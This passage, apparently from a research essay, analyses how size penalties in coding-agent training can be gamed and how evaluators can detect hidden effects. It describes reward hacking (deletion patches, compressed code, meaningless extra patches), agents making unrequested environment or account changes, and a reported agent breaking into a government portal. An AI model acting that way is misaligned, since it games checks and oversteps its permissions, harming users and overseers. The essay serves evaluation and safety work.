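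Part of the gap came from broken acceptance tests. Some test scripts checked only whether the program exited without an error code, so a patch could pass with the wrong output. Qi and colleagues set those patches aside and looked at the plausible ones, which gave the right output on every input in the test suite. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. They removed a line or block, or inserted a statement that made the function return or the program exit early. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches and 22 of AE's 27.

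GenProg scored each candidate by how many tests it passed. Most defects started with only one failing test, so the score could not show whether a candidate was getting closer to a real fix. Deleting the code that the failing test ran was an easy way to make the test pass if few other tests used that code. Some deletions removed security checks and created new buffer overflows.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. When the researchers reran GenProg with tests that exposed its wrong patches, it found no patches.

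Earlier papers had raised the question of how GenProg could fix bugs with simple patches when people had needed complex ones. From these results, Qi and colleagues concluded that the simple patches were wrong and the complexity was necessary. They give a similar explanation for a study in which people found GenProg's patches easier to maintain than human ones, since code with a missing feature leaves less to maintain. That study gives no indication of whether its participants noticed the errors. Developers in Zhu and colleagues' comparison also found smaller patches easier to review, but every patch in that comparison had passed the tests. Ease of reading is a much less reliable guide to quality when a patch may leave out something necessary.

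Deletion is sometimes the correct fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from PHP, where developers fixed a string-comparison function by removing an `if` statement, and a patch from the repair tool Kali had the same effect. A rule against deletions would reject such fixes, so it is better to test whether a deletion removed a fault or a feature.

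Limiting or minimising patches did not solve the problem for these systems. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, an earlier name for RSRepair, on 998 buggy versions of small C programs written by students. Each program had two independent test suites. The course instructor wrote one from the assignment, and the researchers built the other, mostly with an automatic tool, to cover every branch of a model solution. The repair tools used one suite, and the researchers held back the other to check the patches.

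The patches often passed the visible suite but broke behaviour that only the held-out suite covered. GenProg trims unnecessary edits from a patch once it passes. Earlier work had claimed that this makes patches less specific to the tests, but Smith and colleagues found no such benefit.

TrpAutoRepair strictly limits patch size by allowing only one edit per patch. It was more likely to break something on programs that already passed most of their tests, and often left them worse than before. GenProg, which can combine several edits, overfit the visible tests less on such programs. The one-edit limit may have caused this difference, but the two tools also search for patches differently.

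Patches were better when the visible test suite covered more of the program, and when it was written by a person from the requirements rather than generated automatically. The student programmers also wrote fixes that were too specific to the tests they had, and neither tool did significantly better than the students.

### Measuring what a patch leaves out

A pass rate doesn't distinguish an agent that fixed two of three bugs from one that fixed none. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) introduces a measure that does, called bug-level recall. Language models insert known bugs into working programs, in most cases by changing a single line, and the benchmark combines up to four of them in one program. For each bug *i*, the evaluation builds a program that contains the model's edit for that bug and the reference fixes for all the others. If *F*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when this program passes every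 test and 0 otherwise, the recall for a program with *k* bugs is

recall = (*F*<sub>1</sub> + … + *F*<sub>k</sub>) / *k*.

If the shop's software had tests for all three imports, the patch that repairs only the orders import would fail overall but have a recall of 1/3. A patch that repaired all three imports but broke something unrelated would also fail overall, with a recall of 1.

The researchers inspected failing patches that contained some correct edits. In 31.4% of them, the model fixed some bugs and missed others but made no unnecessary edits. In another 29.4%, it missed bugs and also made unnecessary or harmful edits. The remaining 39.2% fixed every original bug but introduced new errors. The models had all been instructed to edit minimally, so the first two groups are direct observations of under-editing under that instruction.

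The instruction does not appear to have caused the omissions, because recall was lower when the prompt allowed edits of any size. However, the measure itself favours small edits. The next table gives scores on the harder part of the benchmark, which has bugs of up to 30 lines, some in full repositories. Precision is the share of edited lines that the fixes needed, with a small tolerance.

| Model | Programs passing all tests | Bug-level recall | Precision |
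|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 83.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 83.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.4% | 62.3% | 45.7% |

GPT-5.1-Codex's average recall is almost ten points lower than its pass rate. It should be at least as high, because a program that passes all its tests should have no bugs left. The model rewrites a lot of code, and the evaluation often cannot match a rewrite to individual bugs. Of the passing patches with imperfect recall that the researchers inspected, 70% were correct but had restructured the program too heavily to get full credit. Some of the apparent benefit of minimal-edit prompts may therefore come from making edits easier to match.

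Bug-level recall also depends on the tests. The benchmark keeps an inserted bug only if it makes the program fail, which excludes faults like the untested invoice import. To find those, an evaluation needs held-out tests that were not used to write or reward the patch. *PatchBench* uses related attacks to expose checks that are too narrow and harmless inputs to expose checks that are too broad.

An agent can't see SWE-bench's tests while it works, but the tests are not held out if a trainer also uses them to compute the reward. A trainer could split each task's tests, reward the model on one part, and track its pass rate on both parts while increasing the size penalty. If the pass rate held steady on the rewarded tests but fell on the others, the model would be shortening its diffs by leaving out work that the reward does not check.

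Tasks whose correct fix is known to be large give an agent more to leave out, but they reveal an omission only if the tests cover the whole fix. On SWE-bench Pro, where the tests require only about half of the developers' code, Goel and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Luna's patches with the developers' own on 345 tasks. Luna's patches averaged 9.0 code blocks, compared with 12.4 for the developers'. Luna may have found solutions that needed less code or skipped work that the tests didn't check, and the pass rate can't be used to tell which.

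DeepSWE's tasks ask for new features, and its patches have about six times as many blocks as those on SWE-bench Verified. Across 17 models, those that solved more of these tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between the share of tasks solved and necessity. On SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes are small, the correlation was only −0.10. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest necessity score on DeepSWE, 0.866, and solved 49.6% of the tasks, while Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest, 0.730, and solved 68.1%. A team that chose its model by how little unneeded code it leaves would therefore tend to choose one that solves fewer tasks of this size, although the correlation does not show that writing extra code helps a model succeed.

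## The same change counted as smaller

An agent can do all the required work and still lower its diff size by writing the change with fewer of the units being counted. No published study appears to have measured whether coding models put more code on each line or compress their code to get under a size limit. But the incentive to do so can be calculated, and models rewarded on other counts have behaved similarly.

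### One fix in five versions

Suppose a shop's checkout function charges everyone full price. Members should get 5 dollars off, and other customers should get 3 dollars off when the total is above 100. A developer inserts six lines before the function returns `total`:

```python
discount = 0
if customer.is_member:
    discount = 5
elif total > 100:
    discount = 3
total = total - discount
```

A conditional expression does the same in one line:

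```python
total -= 5 if customer.is_member else 3 if total > 100 else 0
```

Arithmetic also works, because Python treats true as 1 and false as 0 when multiplying:

```python
total -= 5 * customer.is_member or 3 * (total > 100)
```

The developer can also shrink the six-line version less drastically, by putting `discount = 5` and `discount = 3` on the same lines as their conditions or by shortening `discount` to `d`.

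| Version | Lines | Characters | Tokens | Syntax-tree nodes | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 6 | 85 | 24 | 21 | 2 |
| Packed lines | 4 | 85 | 24 | 21 | 2 |
| Short variable name | 6 | 57 | 24 | 21 | 2 |
| Conditional expression | 1 | 49 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 42 | 15 | 12 | 1 |

The character counts leave out spaces and line breaks, and the nodes are the statements and expressions in Python's own syntax tree.

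Cognitive complexity, devised by G. Ann Campbell of the code-checking company SonarSource, scores how hard a program's control flow is to follow. Each `if`, `elif`, loop or conditional expression adds one point. An `if`, loop or conditional expression inside another such structure adds one more point per level of nesting. A run of the same logical operator, such as `or`, also adds one point. The readable version scores 2, for its `if` and its `elif`. The one-line conditional scores 3, for its two conditional expressions and the nesting of one inside the other.

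Packing lines lowers only the line count, and shortening a name lowers only the character count. Rewriting the logic as a single arithmetic expression lowers every measure of size. That version also has the lowest complexity score, although many reviewers would probably find it the hardest to read. It crashes if `is_member` is `None` for a guest, while the other versions treat the guest as a non-member.

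Shorter code can be just as clear. Most Python developers, for example, would write the last line of the readable version as `total -= discount`. A low count therefore doesn't prove that a model has gamed the measure.

Compression matters most when the patches being compared are close in size. In *can tinygrad win*, geohot (2025) concedes that line count is an imperfect proxy for complexity but argues that it might mean something when programs differ by multiple orders of magnitude. He was comparing tinygrad, the machine-learning library he founded, which then had about 14,500 lines, with much larger competitors. Writing style can't explain a hundredfold difference between two libraries, but it can easily change which of two patches is shorter when one has three lines and the other has six.

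### Formatting before counting

An automatic formatter such as Black for Python or rustfmt for Rust puts packed statements back on separate lines. Zhong and colleagues run rustfmt on both versions of a function, then remove comments and blank lines before measuring the distance between them. In the checkout example, a formatter would turn the packed version back into the readable one, so packing would not make the measured change smaller.

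A formatter also wraps lines that are too long. *SWE-IF* (2025), which pairs coding instructions with automatic checks, recommends a limit of 79 characters, as in Python's classic style guide, to 88, the default in Black. But the conditional expression is only 61 characters before indentation, so it stays on one line.

Counting statements instead of lines removes the benefit of packing several statements onto one line, but an agent could still lower the count by putting a great deal of work into one chain of method calls. The documentation for ESLint's *max-lines-per-function*, a rule that limits the length of JavaScript functions, gives an example of a long nested chain. Developers often break such a chain over many lines for readability, although it can be a single statement.

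Zhu and colleagues count tokens partly so that the length of variable names doesn't affect the measurement. Packing code onto fewer lines doesn't change the token count either, but rewriting the logic does, as the drop from 24 tokens to 15 shows.

Both groups strip comments before measuring the distance, so an agent gains nothing by leaving out an explanation. But this also means that changes to comments don't count, so an agent could delete a warning that the next developer needs, or add three paragraphs of commentary, without affecting the measurement.

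Zhong and colleagues multiply characters by lines in their reward to capture both how much text changed and how many places the edit touched. This makes it less useful to shrink only one of the two counts, but compressed logic shrinks both. If the developer's patch is the readable checkout fix, a correct patch of the same size earns 0.75 under their formula. The one-line conditional earns 0.95 for the same behaviour, and a formatter would not close this gap. These scores are calculated from the counts in the table, and the numbers would differ in Rust, the language Zhong and colleagues train on.

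An agent can also move code out of the region being measured. Zhong and colleagues let the model add helper functions and count their characters and lines as added. If the measure covered only the body of the repaired function, an agent could lower its score by moving most of a fix into a helper.

### A penalty on complexity

Compressed code is often harder to follow, so a trainer might add a penalty for cognitive complexity. When Zhu and colleagues added one to their edit-size reward, the repairs became larger and more complex. They attributed this to the coarseness of the complexity score, which changes only in whole points and stays the same after many edits, such as changing `<` to `<=` or renaming every variable in the function. Coarseness would explain why the penalty didn't help, but it is less clear why the repairs became more complex than those of a model trained on correctness alone.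 The experiment used one small model and very small bugs, so a different penalty weight or larger tasks might give another result.

An agent can also game a penalty on complexity. In the checkout example, the penalty would discourage the nested conditional but favour the arithmetic version over the readable one.

### Dividing by the longer program

Zhu and colleagues divide token distance by the length of the longer version, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. It also makes each additional token cheaper. If a repair inserts *n* tokens into a function of *L* tokens and leaves the rest alone, the edit distance is *n* and the longer version has *L* + *n* tokens. The normalised distance is therefore

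*d* = *n* / (*L* + *n*).

The next table uses *L* = 100, which is close to the median of 102 tokens in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark.

| Tokens inserted | Normalised distance | Cost of one more token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.0069 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.0006 |

Cutting ten tokens from a 20-token insertion lowers the distance by 0.076, but cutting ten from a 300-token insertion lowers it by only 0.006. The incentive to trim is therefore weakest for the most bloated repairs. Subtracting the reference patch's distance does not change this. A capped penalty has the same effect more abruptly, because lines beyond the cap add nothing to it.

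The penalty also depends on the length of the function being edited. Inserting 20 tokens incurs a penalty of 0.38 in the benchmark's shortest function (32 tokens) and 0.05 in its longest (364 tokens). An agent that can choose where to put new code can therefore reduce its penalty by adding the code to a function that is already long.

Normalisation also favours adding code over replacing it. Suppose 60 of a function's 100 tokens are wrong and the correct version needs 60 different ones. The penalty for replacing them is up to 0.60. The agent could instead insert the 60 new tokens above the old code and return early, so the old code never runs. The penalty is then 60/160, or about 0.38. The program behaves the same either way, but the insertion leaves dead code for the next developer to work out. An ordinary count of lines added plus lines removed has a similar bias, because it counts each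 replaced line twice. These biases follow from the formulas, and Zhu and colleagues' experiments do not show whether models exploit them.

### Splitting and merging patches

A limit on the size of each patch can be met by submitting more patches. Suppose a developer wants to rename the function `load` to `load_orders` and update 40 calls to it, which changes 41 lines. If each patch may change at most 25 lines, an agent can do the job in two:

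- **Patch 1** renames the function, updates 20 calls and adds the line `load = load_orders` so that the remaining calls still work. It changes 22 lines.
- **Patch 2** updates the other 20 calls and deletes the temporary line. It changes 21 lines.

Both patches meet the limit, but the total has risen from 41 lines to 43. Reviewers have slightly more to read, and the program has changed just as much.

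Developers often split large changes, and a series of small patches can be easier to review when each makes sense by itself. Splitting is harmful when reviewers can't judge the patches separately. For instance, a patch that adds a function nobody calls yet will pass the existing tests whether or not the function works. Applying the limit to the combined size of a task's patches removes the incentive to split them, but brings back the problem of tasks that need a large change.

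A capped penalty instead rewards bundling. With a penalty of 0.005 per line and a cap of 0.1 per patch, two unrelated 40-line fixes lose 0.2 points as separate patches and 0.1 points as one. If the agent is scored patch by patch, it gains by combining them, although reviewers would usually want them apart. Normalised distance creates the same incentive, because new code is penalised less in a function that has already grown. Whether a size rule encourages splitting or bundling therefore depends on the shape of the penalty, and in both cases the agent can improve its score without changing less code.

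### What models have done when a count was rewarded

In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's Code | AI and VS Code teams report that a model gamed a patch count in the other direction, by making more patches. The model suggests a developer's next edits as they type. Its response can contain several patches, each listing the lines to remove and add at one location. The teams wanted more responses that covered related edits together, so they added a bonus to the training reward. In one version, a response with two patches gained 0.1 points, three or more gained 0.2, and a single patch lost 0.1. Responses with more than one patch earned the bonus only if a language model rated their quality at 0.7 or higher.

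The teams compared nine candidate models trained with variants of this bonus and nine trained without it. The figures are medians on an offline benchmark.

| | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Patches per response | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Suggestions accepted | 30.7% | 34.4% |
| Suggestions rejected | 21.6% | 23.0% |
| Invalid patches | 0.73% | 0.56% |

The number of patches rose slightly, but most measures of quality got worse. The rejection rate did not get worse, although it varied more among the candidates with the bonus. The teams found that models had learned to add meaningless patches, such as trivial comments. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to encourage. They removed the bonus and moved such trade-offs into the instructions for the language model that grades responses.

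The two groups also differed in other ways, and the teams draw no statistical or causal conclusions from the comparison. The trivial comments are better evidence than the medians because they show how the models raised the count. The quality threshold evidently did not prevent these comments. But adding a pointless comment is much easier than compressing a fix without breaking it, so the case does not show how readily a model would find ways to make its patches count as smaller.

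The closest evidence of compression comes from ordinary prose. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) fine-tuned a language model on a task with a length penalty. Given two ways to express the same meaning, the model learned to choose the one that used fewer tokens, even when this made its language less like human writing. English often allows such a choice, as in "the file that the agent changed" and "the file the agent changed". The model also came to prefer shorter versions of kinds of phrasing that had not appeared in training.

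*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports something similar in models' written reasoning. Under pressure to be brief, a model adopted a compressed style with fewer linking words such as "but". It largely returned to more natural language when later training focused on accuracy. A size penalty on code could plausibly have the same effect, but code has to keep passing its tests, and the model may rarely produce the shortest version.

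Zhu and colleagues found little sign that models trained or told to edit less were compressing their code. The reward penalized tokens, but the trained model's repairs were also small by other measures. They averaged 0.65 lines more than the known fix, compared with 1.26 and 1.72 for models trained in two other ways to prefer the smallest of several sampled repairs. They also added much less complexity than repairs from the model trained on correctness alone, whereas nesting conditional expressions to save tokens should have increased complexity.

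Prompts had a similar effect. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, both patch size and added complexity fell in 43 of the 50 settings. Added complexity rose in the other seven. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, it rose from 1.56 to 1.72 even though the excess distance shrank. Some of those models may have written denser code, but the passing repairs under the two prompts also didn't cover exactly the same bugs. With the three-line budget, Qwen3-14B's added complexity fell from 0.32 to 0.06.

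These models had little reason to compress their code, because every known fix in the benchmark already fits on one or two lines. A proper test would set a size limit smaller than any readable fix, then check whether models exceed it, leave work out or write denser code.

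## Effects that a diff does not record

Even a heavily compressed fix appears in the diff, where a reviewer can object to it, but some of an agent's other changes do not. If an agent can complete a task either by editing tracked code or by making a change that the diff does not record, a size penalty favours the unrecorded change. Several recent studies measure how often agents make unneeded changes outside the code, but none tests whether a size penalty makes such changes more common.

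### What a diff covers

Version control tracks only the files that developers tell it to track. Most projects have ignore lists that leave some files untracked, usually build output, caches, local settings and passwords, because these differ between machines or don't belong in a shared history. Version control does not track anything outside the repository.

| What the agent changes | Example | In the diff? |
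|---|---|---|
| Tracked file | A corrected function | Yes |
| New file | A script that reproduces the bug | Only if the comparison includes new files |
| Ignored or generated file | Local settings, a compiled program | No |
| Installed package | An older version of a library | Only if the agent also edits the list of dependencies |
| Database | A deleted column | Only the script that deleted it, if the agent saved one in a tracked file |
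| Running service | A server restarted with new settings | No |
| Account or remote system | A changed permission, a sent email | No |

Even inside the repository, a diff can miss changes, depending on the command used. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) warns that a plain `git diff` misses some changes to tracked, staged and newly created files. The command leaves out changes the agent has already staged (marked for the next commit) and new files that Git is not yet tracking.

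A diff also does not record what the code does when it runs. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026) describes a repair that deletes a cache file before reporting an error. The developers' fix corrects the error handling without deleting anything. The diff shows a reviewer the line that deletes the file, but it does not show the resulting loss, and a repair can pass the target test and still delete the file.

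A diff can include lines that the agent did not write. In *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, about 200 of 220 diffs from one project contained identical lines produced by setting up the container, the isolated system in which the agent worked. A size penalty would count these lines against the agent, although a fixed penalty per line would still rank attempts correctly if they all contained the same extra lines.

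### One conflict, two fixes

Suppose the shop's software uses two outside packages, `invoicer` and `datetools`. `invoicer` calls a function that `datetools` removed in version 3.0. The project lists its packages in a tracked file, `requirements.txt`, which includes the line `datetools>=2`. A fresh installation therefore gets version 3.0, and the program crashes whenever it creates an invoice.

An agent can fix the conflict in the repository by changing that line to `datetools>=2,<3` and reinstalling, which produces a diff with one line removed and one added. Or it can install version 2.9 on its own machine and leave the file alone, which produces an empty diff. The tests pass on that machine in both cases, but after the second fix, everyone who installs the project afresh still gets version 3.0 and the crash.

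If passing earns 1 point and each changed line costs 0.005, the better-scoring fix depends on where the tests run:

| Where the tests run | Edit the requirements | Change only the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own machine | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A new machine built from the submitted files | 0.99 | 0 |
| A fixed machine with version 3.0 already installed | −0.01 | 0 |

In the first row, the two fixes would score the same without the penalty, and the penalty makes the local one score higher. The gap is only 0.01 points, but when every attempt passes, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a small gap count as much as a large one.

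An agent can leave an older version of a package installed without trying to hide it. Installing an older version is a normal way to check whether the package caused a crash, and once the tests pass, the task looks finished.

Building a new machine from the submitted files removes the incentive to fix only the local machine. Testing on a fixed machine also gives the local fix no credit, but it fails the correct fix too. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) identifies this problem in existing benchmarks, which do not always reread the requirements after applying a patch. A valid patch that changes a dependency can then fail because the grader runs it with the old packages.

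Agents sometimes leave a needed package off the dependency list, though other mistakes are more common. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini the same 100 prompts, which explicitly asked them to list every dependency. They then tried to run the resulting 300 projects on clean machines, and 205 ran without help. Undeclared packages caused 10 of the 95 failures, while bugs in the code caused 50. The results do not show whether an agent had installed a missing package locally or forgotten it.

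### Why omitted attributes can get worse

In the first row of the dependency example, the agent increases its reward by making the diff smaller, but leaves a project that others can't install, which does not affect the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such trade-offs.

They describe the state of the world by *L* attributes, *s* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>L</sub>). A person's utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is also continuous and increases with every attribute. When *C*(*s*) = 0, raising one attribute therefore requires lowering another. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value, *b*<sub>i</sub>. The agent maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

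Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. They prove this by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would increase, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and cannot fall below 0. If the proxy counts only the first two, the system raises each of them to about 7.1 and lowers the others to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

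A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to any chosen level. The first is that, for every utility level *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set, meaning here a closed set that does not extend to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

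Diminishing returns can produce this situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂*U*/∂*s*<sub>i</sub>) / (∂*C*/∂*s*<sub>i</sub>),

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The conditions hold if each sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as its attribute grows, *U* and *C* are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and every attribute always costs at least some minimum amount to increase. An agent that keeps increasing the counted attributes then gains less and less utility from them, while the omitted ones keep falling.

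Some of these assumptions fit a coding agent under a size penalty. The reward counts passing tests and a small diff, but omits other things people value, such as intact data and a project that installs on other machines. The dependency conflict also involves a real tradeoff, because declaring the right version adds two lines to the diff. But many of the things the reward omits do not conflict with a small diff. Deleting a customer database would not shorten most patches, so the penalty usually neither encourages nor discourages it.

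The model fits less well at the extremes. A diff can't be smaller than empty, and an agent can't pass more than all the tests. Once it reaches both limits, the proxy can't improve further, so the pressure on omitted attributes can stop before they reach their floors. The floors also differ greatly. An agent in a disposable container may at worst break a container that was about to be deleted, whereas one with access to a live customer database can do much more damage. The theorems therefore give good reason to expect some loss where diff size competes with an omitted attribute, but they do not predict a collapse.

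Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the agent must hold every omitted attribute constant and the proxy otherwise matches the person's utility. Formal impact measures are attempts to approximate that restriction.

### Measurements of unneeded changes

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures what coding agents change beyond the request, using about 7,400 tasks built from 115 repositories. In one group of tasks, the agent has to run or test a single function without making unnecessary changes to the repository or its environment. Gemini 3 Flash read the agents' logs and flagged environment changes that the task did not require, such as installing packages or changing system settings.

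The table gives the share of runs flagged in this group for each agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools.

| Framework | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 2.5% | 11.0% | 3.5% |
| OpenHands | 16.5% | 53.0% | 3.5% |
| Agno | 0.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Claude Code, which the researchers ran only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, made unneeded environment changes in 28% of these runs and left behind unrequested files in 79%. When the task was to write a function, it made unneeded environment changes in 9.8% of runs.

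The framework seems to matter a great deal, since Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the environment almost five times as often in OpenHands as in smolagents. An agent can also have a low rate because it fails its tasks, not because it is careful. This may be true of Agno, which failed between 83.5% and 98% of these tasks, while Claude Code failed only 0.5%.

These figures do not directly measure effects missing from a diff, because the flagged actions include `git checkout`, which can change tracked files. The judge agreed with human annotators about environment changes in 92.5% of a 200-run sample, but when violations are rare, even a judge that flagged nothing would agree with people most of the time. The models are also about a year old or older.

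Do and colleagues added rules to the prompt about staying within the task and inspecting the relevant code first. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, unneeded environment changes fell from 26.2% to 17.6% of runs in OpenHands but rose from 6.5% to 8.3% in smolagents. Both agents also failed more tasks. These rules are the closest the experiments come to a minimal-diff instruction, but they addressed the agent's general conduct rather than the size of its patch.

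Agents that work in other software also make changes beyond the request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of the changes the user had authorised. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised change, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected people outside the workspace, for example through an email.

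Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. The rate falls to 4.1% without the ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask a question first and any change counted as unauthorised. Even the lower rate could matter for an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists similar behaviour by computer-use agents, which operate a computer's applications and settings for a user. Examples include deleting files, changing network settings, altering accounts and sending messages that the user did not intend.

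None of these studies compared agents with and without a size penalty or a minimal-diff instruction. They show that agents make unneeded changes even without pressure to keep diffs small, but not whether that pressure would lead to more of these changes. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with the penalty and one without, on tasks that the agent could pass either by editing code or by changing its environment. If the penalised copy changed the environment more often, the penalty would be a likely cause.

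### A serious effect with no diff

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to study public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got around access restrictions and wrote files to an internal server. The government said the agent opened public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government does not believe the agent accessed personal information.

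OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred. The agent was doing research rather than editing a repository, and the public accounts do not suggest that a size penalty was involved. The case is relevant only because the serious effects were on somebody else's system, so a diff of the agent's own files could not have recorded them.

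### Recording more than the diff

**Comparing system state.** An evaluator can record the state of a whole system before and after the agent works, then check every difference against what the task allowed. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) does this for a database's contents, user permissions and settings. The researchers first damaged the databases in known ways to make sure the comparison would detect the damage. They do not treat the agent's account of its work as evidence.

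Such a comparison can find damage that an ordinary success check misses. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused 20 cases of damage on the main task, and the benchmark's check scored 18 of them as successes. The check tested the status of a change request, which the agents had left unchanged while altering other text, such as the description or the implementation plan.

Comparing state after every command can also help the agent correct itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested agents on 11 tasks in which a routine command also destroys files. None of the agents reliably prevented the damage with ordinary tools, and Claude Code failed all but one task. The researchers then gave agents a file system that lists every created, changed or deleted file after each command and lets them restore an earlier snapshot. In one task, Claude noticed that a formatting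 command had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents, so it restored an earlier snapshot.

A diff covers only the systems that someone chose to record. It also misses anything the agent changes and then restores between snapshots, and on a live system it has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. Reading a confidential file may leave the recorded state unchanged. The database researchers planned to measure whether agents copied protected records into their output but did not implement that check.

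**Clean rebuilds.** Installing the project on a new machine would immediately expose the local fix for `datetools`. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) applies the same idea to setting up software. The agent must list every installation command, and the evaluation runs those commands in a fresh container, so any step the agent leaves out is missing there.

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) tested 600 projects by three coding agents in four programming languages, running each project in a clean container. On the first attempt, 96% of Claude Code's JavaScript projects ran, but only 18% of its Java projects did. Each agent then received the error messages and had up to ten chances to repair its project. After the repairs, at least 94% of every agent's projects ran in each language. The early failures include mistakes in the code as well as missing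 packages, but testing in a clean container exposed both.

A rebuild tests only the parts of a program that run, so it may not reveal that the agent failed to declare a package needed only for a rarely used option. Vangala and Malik also traced which packages each program loaded, to find those that the agent had declared unnecessarily. Their tracing misses some C++ libraries because the compiler copies their code into the finished program, which then has no separate file to load. A rebuild also doesn't check databases, accounts or remote systems.

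**Logs of external actions.** For remote systems, an evaluator can log each request the agent makes and compare it with what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* does this for every successful change to an email, calendar event or ticket. It does not check reads, so it would not flag an agent for opening non-public files. Checking reads too would close that gap, but only for tools that the log covers, and an agent with a command line may be able to reach the same system without those tools.

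*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compares judging an agent from the record of its actions with judging it from the resulting state. The two methods fail on different runs, so combining their separate verdicts catches more harm than either alone. Giving a single judge both kinds of evidence works less well, because a judge that has read the record tends to stop checking the state. The agent also writes part of the record, so the agent's wording can influence a judge that relies on it.

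## Refactoring avoided

A diff also can't show how much work a change will save or cause later. This matters most for refactoring, restructuring code to make it easier to understand and change without changing its behaviour. A refactor can touch hundreds of lines without fixing anything today. A size penalty on each task therefore penalizes the agent for the full size of the refactor and gives it no credit for the work saved on later tasks.

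### When copying scores higher

Suppose the shop's software sends orders to couriers, and each courier needs its own file format. An agent can add a courier by copying an existing exporter and changing a few details, which adds 25 lines. Or it can first move the shared steps into one function and make the existing exporters use it, which changes 120 lines. Each new courier then takes 5 lines.

For *n* new couriers, refactoring first takes 120 + 5*n* lines and copying takes 25*n*. The totals meet at six.

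| Couriers added | Lines changed, refactoring first | Lines changed, copying each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 25 |
| 3 | 135 | 75 |
| 6 | 150 | 150 |
| 12 | 180 | 300 |

If passing earns 1 point and each changed line subtracts 0.005, the agent earns 0.875 on the first courier by copying and 0.375 by refactoring. If it copies, it faces the same choice on the next task, with a larger refactor because there is one more exporter to convert. Copying therefore scores higher on each of the twelve tasks, but the penalties for copying total 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for refactoring on the first task.

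Copied code also takes more work to maintain than its line count suggests. A bug in the shared steps needs the same fix in every copy, as with the date bug in the shop's three import routines.

Summing the penalty over a series of tasks would make the refactor worthwhile from the seventh courier on, but only if the agent could tell that a seventh was coming. If the shop never uses more than three couriers, copying takes less code.

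Capping the penalty at 0.1 points per task removes the extra penalty for refactoring on the first courier, because copying and refactoring both lose 0.1. If the penalty instead subtracts the size of the developer's patch from the size of the agent's diff, copying still scores higher.

These numbers are invented. The studies below tested or observed agents without a size penalty, so they provide a baseline for how agents handle refactoring.

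### Refactors that the user requests

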